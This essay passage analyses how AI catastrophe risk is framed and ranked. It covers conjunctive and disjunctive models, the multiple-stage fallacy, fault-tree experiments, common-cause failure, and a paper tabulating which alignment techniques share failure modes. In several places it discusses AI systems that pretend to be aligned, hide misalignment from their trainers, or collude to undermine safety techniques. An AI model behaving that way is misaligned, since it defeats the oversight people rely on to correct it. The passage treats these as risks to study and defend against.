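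In the notation of the invariance proof, φ is the rule for which combinations of factors lead to catastrophe, and P gives the probabilities of those combinations. The mechanism belongs to φ, and the separate uncertainties belong to P. For example, parallel lights that share one socket are still in parallel, even though a power cut would turn them all off. So when two people agree that a risk is "really" conjunctive, one might mean that catastrophe needs every factor, and the other that there are many independent reasons to doubt it will happen.

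### Where one factor ends and another begins

Whether a risk counts as conjunctive depends on how people define its factors as well as on the mechanism behind it. Soares told Carlsmith that alignment doesn't have to be extraordinarily hard for everyone to die, only to take longer than the time between the first team having a capable enough AGI and somebody deploying one. If he is right, survival depends on whether the time alignment takes is shorter than the time available, and "alignment is easy" and "there is enough time" are rough descriptions of those two quantities.

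Suppose the research could take 2, 8 or 14 years, the available time could be 5, 11 or 17 years, and humanity survives if the research finishes in time. If "easy" means the research takes 2 years and "plenty of time" means 17 years are available, the two factors look like alternatives. Either is enough on its own, because 2 years of research fits into even the shortest period and 17 years is enough for even the longest research.

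Now suppose "easy" means the research takes eight years or less, and "plenty of time" means 11 years or more. The two together guarantee survival, but neither alone does any longer, because eight years of research won't fit into five years and 14 won't fit into 11. The factors now look like joint requirements, though only the writer's cutoffs have changed.

This is consistent with the invariance proof, which keeps the factors fixed, but it makes it harder to say that AI risk simply is conjunctive or disjunctive. The mechanism here is a race between research and deployment, and neither term describes how long each takes.

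### Factors that people can change in several ways

The choice of factors matters even more when people want to act on them. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a medical example with made-up numbers. Researchers find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that there are two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets vary in how much they change each kind, so experiments with different diets give different results.

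In the example, a person's total cholesterol is "medium" if either HDL or LDL is high and the other is low. The chance of heart disease is 10% if a treatment gets someone to medium with high HDL and low LDL, but 80% if it does so with low HDL and high LDL. The other figures in the example imply an average of about 48% for the whole population, so bringing total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. They also imply that about 61% of people whose cholesterol is already medium have heart disease, but neither treatment would produce that rate.

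Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They suggest that a researcher asked what medium cholesterol does to the heart could report the whole range, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching that level, or say that the question has no answer yet. Reporting 10% alone would be misleading, but a randomised trial of one treatment could produce that kind of answer without showing that it depended on how cholesterol was changed. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) adds that badly defined variables can also cause mistakes when researchers use standard methods to search data for causes.

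Claims about social categories have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* discusses the statistician Paul Holland's example that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim is unclear because "changing whether someone is female" could mean several different things.

"Alignment fails" is a bundled factor of this kind. Among other things, Soares expected that before the end, a team whose AI had been drawing up plans to kill everyone would retrain it until it no longer seemed to be doing so. The training would have removed only the visible signs, but it would count as progress on alignment by the team's own measure.

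To see how that affects a ranking, suppose a system has a 30% chance of being visibly misaligned and a 20% chance of being covertly misaligned. Operators usually stop visible misalignment, so it leads to catastrophe 10% of the time, compared with 70% for covert misalignment. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 17%. Three research programmes each cut the chance of misalignment from 50% to 40%.

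| | Visibly misaligned | Covertly misaligned | Misaligned in total | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 30% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Fix visible cases | 20% | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Fix covert cases | 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Fix some visible cases and hide others | 10% | 30% | 40% | 22% |

A funder who only has the factor "misaligned" would divide 17% by 50% and get a 34% chance of catastrophe if the system is misaligned. She would predict that any of the programmes lowers the risk to 0.4 × 0.34, or 13.6%, but none of them does. She would prefer a monitoring project that cuts the risk by five points at the same cost to any alignment programme, since she expects those to cut it by 3.4 points. If she splits the factor into covert and visible misalignment, fixing covert cases ranks first, with a cut of seven points, and monitoring ranks second. Fixing visible cases cuts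 the risk by only one point, and hiding the misalignment increases it.

So splitting a factor leaves the total risk at 17%, but it can change a ranking by separating projects that the funder had treated as the same.

### How far to split

People who split factors need to know when to stop. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adopts a rule from the philosopher James Woodward and others that a variable is suitable for studying its effect on an outcome only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that outcome. Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect in question is reasonably definite and researchers can work it out from the intervention with the resources they have.

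Whether a factor passes depends on which effect people care about. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol and is 30% at the medium level, whatever the mix of the two kinds. Combining the two kinds is then harmless in a study of heart disease, but it would still mislead researchers studying another illness in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Dong concludes that it's better to ask whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular study than to ask whether it is a cause at all.

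By that standard, "alignment fails" may be good enough for estimating the total risk, and for comparing alignment research with other work if all the alignment projects have similar effects. It isn't good enough for choosing between projects that address different kinds of misalignment. Evaluating a whistleblower law and a tool for detecting hidden goals might require splitting the risk in still other ways.

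The test can be made exact by writing the risk as

R = Σ P(c) r(c)

where c is one combination of the bundled factors, P(c) is its probability, and r(c) is the chance of catastrophe given that combination. A funder can safely treat an intervention as changing only P(c) if r(c) stays the same afterwards. In the example, r for a misaligned system starts at 34%. It rises to 40% after the programme that fixes visible cases, falls to 25% after the one that fixes covert cases, and rises to 55% after the one that hides some of them.

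### How this fits with the invariance result

The view that risks have a real structure is compatible with the invariance result, because the proof takes φ, P and the set of interventions as given and doesn't show that they are correct. If two people disagree about whether a misaligned system could be stopped, at most one of them is right.

The proof requires Pₐ, the probability of every relevant combination after an intervention, which a bundled model may not provide. "Cut the chance of misalignment by ten points" doesn't determine Pₐ when there are three different ways to do it. Adding enough detail to determine Pₐ changes the model, so the ranking may change too.

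Calling a risk "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" does not by itself determine priorities. Under the strictest of the three survival rules above, where any one failure is enough for ruin, time came first only because having enough of it was less likely than easy alignment or a competent culture. If the chance of enough time had been 90% instead of 50%, culture would have come first under the same rule, with a marginal effect of 0.675 against 0.45 for time.

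## The view that wording matters because it changes people's estimates

On the third view, equivalent descriptions should give the same ranking, but people don't treat them as equivalent. Someone who estimates the chance of each step towards catastrophe, and later the chance of each thing that survival requires, may give inconsistent estimates. They may also think of different factors each time. In the notation of the invariance proof, the new wording doesn't change φ, but it changes the P that people put into the calculation. A funder's priorities could then depend on which description she read.

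### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He named six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, while three would give 12.5%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against this kind of reasoning, uses Silver's forecast as its main example. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. According to the entry, a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, and the mistake was more likely in the estimates for the last two stages. On Silver's figures, Trump had at most one chance in sixteen of passing the first four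 stages, so once he had passed them, the picture of him as a weak candidate was probably wrong.

The fallacy combines three errors. The first is failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that all the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know to do this find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds. The second is overlooking alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never needed the sixth. The third is a reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. According to Arbital, a motivated sceptic will also be tempted to lengthen the list.

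Failing to condition on earlier outcomes can cause large errors. In the earlier example of a candidate who may be an effective campaigner, his chance of winning any one contest is 55%. If he has already won two, he is very probably effective, and his chance of winning the third is about 87%. A forecaster who uses 55% for all three contests will estimate his chance of winning them all at less than half its correct value.

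Yudkowsky concludes that people should give up the method altogether, and calls it "a doomed methodology". The usual reply is that the method is only the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is true of any events, however many there are. If the answer is wrong, either one of the inputs is wrong or the list describes only one of several routes to the outcome. Carlsmith's six premises have this form, and he allows for other routes. Saying that his report commits the multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a weak objection unless the critic says which number is too low, as Soares did by supplying his own.

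It's also easy to overcorrect. Someone might argue that a six-stage estimate is almost bound to be too low because the forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the others, which leaves only an 8% chance of avoiding an underestimate throughout. But this argument also multiplies middling probabilities across six stages, so it is open to the same objection. It also ignores that an overestimate at one stage can offset an underestimate at another.

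Silver's forecast isn't strong evidence that multiplying the probabilities of stages usually gives answers that are too low, since people remember it only because Trump won. A fair test would need many such forecasts, including some of events that never happened. Psychologists in the 1970s also reported that breaking a question into parts can improve people's judgments, which is some evidence on the other side.

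### The same mistake with a list of routes

The opposite error is to list many routes to an outcome, give each a modest probability, and combine them into a large one. Someone who never assigns less than 1% to anything will get a total of at least 63% from a hundred independent routes. If the routes exclude one another, their probabilities add up. Twelve routes at 8% each make 96%, and a thirteenth takes the total to 104%, which exposes the mistake because a probability can't exceed 100%.

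People seldom do this sum explicitly. More often they say that the case for something is disjunctive and let the listener conclude that it must be likely, so there are no figures to check. Having many parts doesn't make a disjunctive argument mistaken, any more than it does a conjunctive one. A disjunctive argument is mistaken only if the estimates for its branches are too high or the total ignores overlap between them.

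By De Morgan's laws, overestimating the chance that at least one of several failures happens is the same as underestimating the chance that they are all avoided. A person who answers "50%" to six questions gets a risk of 1.6% if the questions are about what catastrophe requires, and 98.4% if they are about what survival requires. Both figures reflect little more than the repeated answer of 50%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought its framing might bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates of the risk. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he complains that the report is about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. But these are partly different questions, because a world that is unharmed in 2070 but still in danger would have avoided catastrophe without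 reaching the safe state. People should give different probabilities for the two outcomes, so a gap between their answers needn't be a bias.

### Fault trees for a car that won't start

An experiment about cars gives better evidence that a description changes people's estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people read a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Their main diagram covered the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief), each listing specific causes, and a seventh for all other problems.

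College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start. Using a diagram of possible causes, they estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. The full diagram went to 93 students, while 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them were told that the named branches probably didn't cover every cause.

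A student who noticed what was missing should have moved those failures into "all other problems", but most students didn't. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that the students with the full diagram put 7.8% of failures in that category. Based on that group's answers, the 29 students should have put 46.8% there but put 14%, and the 26 students should have put 61.1% there but put 22.7%.

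The experimenters then repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and sixteen saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The table shows only the branches that appear in both diagrams, so the rows for the full diagram don't add up to 100%.

| | Battery | Fuel | Engine | All other problems | What "all other" should have been |
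|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full diagram | 26.4% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 7.8% | |
| Students, short diagram | 43.2% | 30.9% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 41.0% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, short diagram | 48.3% | 22.9% | 7.3% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the figures suggest the mechanics were somewhat more sensitive. They moved about 41% of the missing failures into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students with the same diagram. There were so few mechanics that it is hard to know how much this difference means. The experiment also doesn't show whose answers were closest to the truth, because it compared them with other people's answers about the full diagram, not with repair records.

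In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This fits the mirror-image error, since a longer list of ways to fail makes failure seem more likely. It doesn't directly test the multiple-stage fallacy, because the diagram's branches are alternatives, so nobody had to multiply the probabilities of a chain of conditions.

Later researchers found the same effect and tried to explain it. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations:

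- availability, meaning that causes come to mind less easily when they aren't on the diagram
- ambiguity, meaning that people aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to
- credibility, meaning that people assume a serious diagram would include everything important

Availability was a general problem, and ambiguity made things worse when the designer couldn't remove it. People had clear expectations of what a credible diagram looks like, but Russo and Kolzow found that these expectations didn't explain the low estimates for "all other problems".

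*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. This fits the mechanics' figures better than the original description of them does. Expertise probably helps, but nobody has experience with AI catastrophe comparable to that of a mechanic who has seen thousands of cars fail to start.

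### Multiplied premises and direct estimates

In AI risk, the nearest thing to a test is to compare people's direct estimate that all of an argument's premises are true with the product of their estimates for each premise. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) to review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) lists their median probabilities for his six premises, in order, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%. The superforecasters' overall estimate that all six would be true was 1%, about five times as high.

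The gap is in the direction that Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but it could come entirely from the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two premises. One gives 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. Each multiplies their two figures to get an overall estimate, so the overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The group appears to have a more than fourfold gap even though each forecaster is consistent. With other numbers, the gap can go the other way.

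The comparison has to be made within each person's answers. In its survey, Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly, and whether it was higher or lower. Carlsmith's post includes the question and links to the individual reviews, but it doesn't tally the answers.

The superforecasters also answered a more direct question, giving a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it arrives by then. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, twelve times the figure from multiplying the premise medians. But the direct question allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe, and it defined AGI differently from the systems in Carlsmith's report, which the superforecasters thought were twice as likely as AGI to arrive by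 2070. Some of the difference therefore comes from estimating different things.

Multiplying premises doesn't always lead people to a low number. Soares got 77% from the short version of Carlsmith's argument. Of the six premises, Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, on whether power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%. They were more pessimistic than he was about the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith said he hadn't moved far towards their estimates, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive.

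### Averages and typical cases

Many of the probabilities in these chains are little better than guesses. Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than people think. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had said an estimate as low as 3% would majorly change its views.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a series of steps much like Carlsmith's. Their overall estimates roughly matched the product of their answers to the steps, which counts against a large multiple-stage effect. However, people who give both on one form may adjust them to fit. Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens. For each step, a computer picks a random person's answer, and it then multiplies the chosen answers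 together.

After 5,000 rounds, about half the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or more. A calculation that ignored the spread of answers had given 18.7%. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, one turns each of the n results into odds, multiplies them together, takes the nth root, and turns that back into a probability. (It is a coincidence that six coin flips give the same 1.6%.)

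The drop occurs because high answers can't make up for low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the total. Six steps at 60% would have given 4.7%.

Whether this changes the risk depends on which average one uses. Suppose catastrophe requires two failures. Each failure's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the two are independent. The risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if each failure had a 50% chance, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means.

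| | Each factor exactly 50% | Mean, if each is 10% or 90% | Median, if each is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs two failures | 25% | 25% | 9% |
| Survival needs two successes | 75% | 75% | 91% |

The bottom row gives the risk in an inverted model, where survival needs two successes with the same uncertain probabilities. In forum discussions, people have claimed that uncertainty lowers both the mean and the median risk in a conjunctive model and raises both in an inverted one. The claim about the mean is wrong, at least if the factors are independent, and the claim about the median is right only for some kinds of uncertainty. For example, if each failure's probability had an 80% chance of being 60% and a 20% chance of being 10%, it would still average 50%, but the median risk in the conjunctive model would rise from 25% to 36%. The geometric mean of the possible risks always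 falls, because a low value lowers the average of the logarithms more than a high value equally far from the mean raises it.

The two rows also describe different rules, so the contrast between them isn't an effect of wording. Reworded in terms of survival, the top row's median risk of 9% becomes a median survival chance of 91%, which is the same estimate.

The mean is normally the right statistic for deciding what to do. If a coin is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, the mean of the two. In the top row, the one case in four where the risk is 81% contributes about four fifths of the total risk. A funder who used the median would mostly ignore that case.

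In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether anything justifies forming a probability from the geometric mean over possible worlds. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, and that Ord was among those who had objected to it. But combining several people's forecasts is a different problem from averaging over one person's uncertainty, and Bates's data could be interpreted as either several forecasts or one person's uncertainty.

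Mixing respondents' answers can also lower the average estimate. If one person gives 10% to both of two steps and another gives 90% to both, multiplying each person's answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Drawing each step's answer from a random person adds two results of 9%, which neither person believes, and lowers the average to 25%. Bates also reran the calculation using only the experts' answers, and again using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In those versions, only about 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%, so the claim that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3% doesn't hold.

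Bates concluded from the spread of results that more should be spent on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and that the best place to start was whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. This is reasonable even if the mean stays the same. In the two-failure example, learning that one failure is 10% likely would cut the estimated risk from 25% to 5%, and learning that it is 90% likely would raise it to 45%. Such research doesn't change either failure, so it isn't an intervention in the sense used here, but it might change which intervention ranks first.

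### When different numbers change the ranking

A biased estimate can change the total risk without changing the order of the interventions. In the earlier example, catastrophe required a misaligned system (50%), deployment despite warnings (40%) and a failure to recover (50%). The licensing rule lowered the risk by five percentage points and the research programme by two.

Suppose a forecaster now splits the failure to recover into "the first attempt to shut the system down fails" and "every later attempt fails too". She gives each 50% because that seems cautious. Without meaning to, she has cut the chance of failing to recover from 50% to 25%, and the total risk from 10% to 5%. The licensing rule now seems to lower the risk by 2.5 points and the research by one point. Both effects have halved, so licensing still ranks first. If the factors are independent, a mistake about a factor that neither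 project touches always changes both effects in the same proportion, whether the risk is purely conjunctive or purely disjunctive.

The change in estimates can still matter to a funder who has other uses for the money. If spending the same sum on preventing pandemics would lower the risk of catastrophe by three points, that project would rank between licensing and research before the forecaster's split and first after it.

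Wording can change the order of the AI projects if it affects a factor that one of them targets. Suppose each project can now lower its own factor by ten points for the same money. With the original figures, cutting deployment lowers the risk by 2.5 points and cutting misalignment lowers it by two, so deployment comes first. Those figures use the funder's answer of 40% when asked how likely developers are to deploy. If she is asked instead how likely they are to hold back and again says 40%, her answer implies a 60% chance of deployment. Cutting misalignment then lowers the risk by three points and cutting deployment still lowers it by 2.5, so misalignment comes first.

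Her two answers add up to 80%, so she could have caught this mistake by asking herself both questions. The mistake wouldn't have mattered if licensing cut deployment by 20 points, as in the original example, because licensing would still be ahead, five points to three.

The car experiment includes both kinds of effect. Among the named causes, students and mechanics both put battery first, then fuel, then engine, and leaving out branches didn't change that order. But "all other problems" should have come first in each of the shortened diagrams, and people put it third. If a given amount of effort could remove a tenth of the failures in any one category, the students with the short diagram would expect to prevent 4.3 failures in every 100 by working on batteries and 1.4 by looking into unlisted causes. The answers from the full diagram give 2.6 for batteries and 4.7 for unlisted causes.

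Splitting a branch may change the order of the named ones too, since *Fault Trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two. Nobody in these experiments had to choose between repairs, so the effect on actual priorities is an inference. If it carries over to AI, a funder with a short list of routes to catastrophe would probably spend too little on looking for routes that aren't on it.

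## Whether the factors fail together

Two people can agree on which combinations of factors lead to catastrophe, and on how likely each factor is, and still rank interventions differently because they disagree about whether the factors tend to occur together.

Suppose humanity survives only if there is enough time, the research succeeds, and governments cooperate. Each of these has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 12.5%. A project that guaranteed one of the three would raise it to 25%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

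Now suppose that all three successes depend on how competent society is. Half the time society is competent, and each success has a 95% chance. The rest of the time, each has a 5% chance. Each success still has a 50% chance overall, and survival still requires all three, but the chance of survival is now 0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.05³, or about 43%. Guaranteeing one success raises it to about 45%, a gain of only 2.4 points.

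The gain is so small because guaranteeing one success only helps if it would otherwise have failed and the other two happen. A competent society rarely fails at just one of the three, and in an incompetent society the other two will probably fail anyway.

Competence is a common cause here, a variable that influences several factors and so makes them occur together. If it influences only some of the factors, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose research and cooperation depend on competence as before, but the amount of time doesn't. One project would guarantee that the research succeeds, and another, at the same cost, would raise the chance of having enough time from 50% to 70%.

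| | Gain from guaranteeing research | Gain from making enough time more likely |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors independent | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| Research and cooperation both depend on competence | 2.4 points | 9 points |

Research ranks first in the top row and time ranks first in the bottom row. In the notation of the invariance proof, both rows have the same φ and the same probability for each factor taken alone. They differ in P, which gives the probability of each combination of factors.

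### Soares on humanity's competence

Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and in his 2022 post he imagined a reader accusing him of the reverse mistake. He agreed that humanity's general competence links the items on his list and that this link raises the chance of survival, but he said that this competence is low.

Much of his evidence came from the coronavirus pandemic. He said the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned people not to use such equipment. He also thought that most technical work on alignment came from his own small community and that most of it didn't address the problems likely to kill everyone.

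Both halves of his answer can be right. If the chance that society is competent in the three-success example is 10% instead of 50%, each success has a 14% chance. Multiplying the three chances as if they were independent gives about a 0.3% chance of survival. The correct figure is about 8.6%, roughly thirty times higher, but that still leaves a risk of more than 90%.

Soares said that no number of additional problems on the list could push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That is true only if a competent society would solve every problem on the list. If it had an independent 95% chance of solving each one, its chance of solving them all would be 86% for three problems, 46% for fifteen, and 8% for fifty.

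Competence may also not be a single factor shared across areas. Soares thinks people tend to assume that the parts of the problem they know least about are being handled well. Technical researchers see that the technical work is going badly but imagine that the policy people are coping, and the policy people imagine the reverse. If he is right, evidence of failure in one area should lower people's expectations in the others. With the original 50% chance that society is competent, learning that one success did not happen cuts the chance of each of the others from 50% to 9.5%.

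But public health agencies handled the pandemic, while a few companies and research groups do most of the work on alignment, so one could do its job badly while the other does well. Someone who keeps the 14% chance for each success but thinks the three are unrelated should put survival at 0.3%, far below the 8.6% that a common cause implies. Work on a single item would then look more worthwhile relative to the total chance of survival, because guaranteeing one success would multiply that chance by about seven. With the common cause, it would raise it by less than a tenth.

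### When one success is enough

If humanity needs only one of the three successes, correlation lowers the chance of survival instead of raising it. Catastrophe then requires all three factors to fail, and a common cause makes that more likely. The table uses the original figures, with a 50% chance of a competent society.

| Humanity survives if it has | Survival, if independent | Gain from guaranteeing one success | Survival, with the common cause | Gain from guaranteeing one success |
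|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three successes | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 42.9% | 2.4 points |
| at least one success | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 57.1% | 42.9 points |

Guaranteeing a success is worth the same under both rules if the factors are independent, but about 18 times as much under the second rule as under the first if they share the common cause. So a funder who learns that failures go together must also know how many successes humanity needs before she can tell whether to care more or less about securing one.

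The bottom row matters for safety engineering because engineers often use defence in depth, which means installing several safeguards when one working safeguard would be enough.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose a power plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it. Each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But the pumps may have the same faulty part or be in the same basement when it floods, which would make them fail together more often.

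Engineers call this common-cause failure. The textbook *Risk Assessment* says two components have a positive dependency if the failure of one makes the other more likely to fail. It notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, suggests handling common causes with the beta-factor model.

The beta-factor model splits a component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those that come from a shared cause, which make up a fraction β of the total. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, calls this the most basic model of its kind because it assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group.

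If Q is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 1% and β = 10%, the shared cause contributes 0.1% and separate failures contribute 0.0081%. The total is about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent pumps. PTC's version leaves out the term for separate failures because it is usually so small.

A third identical pump would only reduce the chance of total failure from about 0.108% to 0.100%, because the shared cause would disable it too. The plant could instead buy a third pump of a different make and put it in another building, where the shared cause can't affect it. Even if this pump fails 5% of the time, five times as often as the others, it is a much better purchase because it reduces the chance that all three fail to about 0.005%.

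To use the model, engineers must decide which components belong in a group. A report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes such a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause. These components usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Nuclear engineers often use more detailed models that also allow a shared cause to disable only part of a group. They can estimate the fractions from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for safeguards against AI catastrophe.

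### Seven alignment techniques and how they might fail

AI companies also appeal to defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far the methods for aligning AI systems would fail under the same conditions. Dung also replied to the paper on survival stories. The published version, Dung and Mai (2026), appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

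If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the probability of catastrophe depends on whether they fail together. It is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

They then examine seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly
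- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI does much of the rating, using rules that people have written
- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes that the model will outperform the supervision
- AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge
- Representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty and then change it
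- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals
- Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and then trains a stronger AI on the combined result

A failure mode, as they define it, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

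- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the technique's costs, such as a less capable system.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very quickly or in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, systems develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine the technique.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
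- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique is vulnerable to the failure mode.

| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
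| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

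They reached these judgments by reasoning about each technique, with some help from published experiments, and ran no tests of their own. For example, they judge RLHF safe from collusion because its ratings come directly from people, but vulnerable to emergent misalignment because that problem was discovered in models that had already gone through RLHF. For debate, they borrow a comparison with gorillas, who couldn't judge a debate between humans under any rules, and conclude that humans might be no better at judging one between much more capable AIs.

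The three cheapest techniques (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization) have almost identical rows in the table. Dung and Mai say this is because all three rely on the usual way of building language models and on evaluation being easier than the task itself. They conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky. The science journalism website Foom notes that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents that mention defence in depth. Dung told the site that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what the approach means for AI safety.

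Their main advice is to favour techniques that don't share failures with the leading ones, often even over techniques that fail less. A less reliable technique can be the better addition. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. One possible addition fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing technique also fails. Another fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing technique. Both techniques fail together 5% of the time with the first addition and 3% with the second.

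Dung and Mai recommend work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they say have the fewest failure modes. Private companies probably won't pay for either, so Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects, and they think Scientist AI is the more tractable of the two. They also want researchers to find out whether debate works with current training methods and can be combined with representation engineering. Together, debate and representation engineering avoid every failure mode in the table except dangerous generalization, though the cost of debate is unclear. Only Scientist AI avoids dangerous generalization, so they also consider dangerous generalization a pressing research area. They suggest keeping some methods in reserve, and proceeding more cautiously with AI development if the failures of all known techniques are highly correlated.

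The text of the paper doesn't always match its table. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would give it four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering. The text also calls extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". Some of the recommendations would still hold if the table matched the text, but iterated amplification would look less attractive.

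A more basic problem is that the table shows the same shared "yes" whether the correlation between two techniques' failures is weak or strong. Suppose two techniques share a failure mode that has a 20% chance of occurring. If both are certain to fail when it occurs, they fail together 20% of the time. If each independently has only a 10% chance of failing when it occurs, they fail together 0.2% of the time.

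Failure modes can also occur together. Dung and Mai argue for combining debate with representation engineering on the grounds that debate catches the deceptive systems that representation engineering misses, while representation engineering still works when debaters collude. But a system inclined to deceive its trainers may well be inclined to collude too, which would make both techniques unreliable. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain, and ask for experiments on which techniques fail together.

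### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how often alignment techniques fail together in dangerous systems. Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same errors, which matters if developers use one model to check another.

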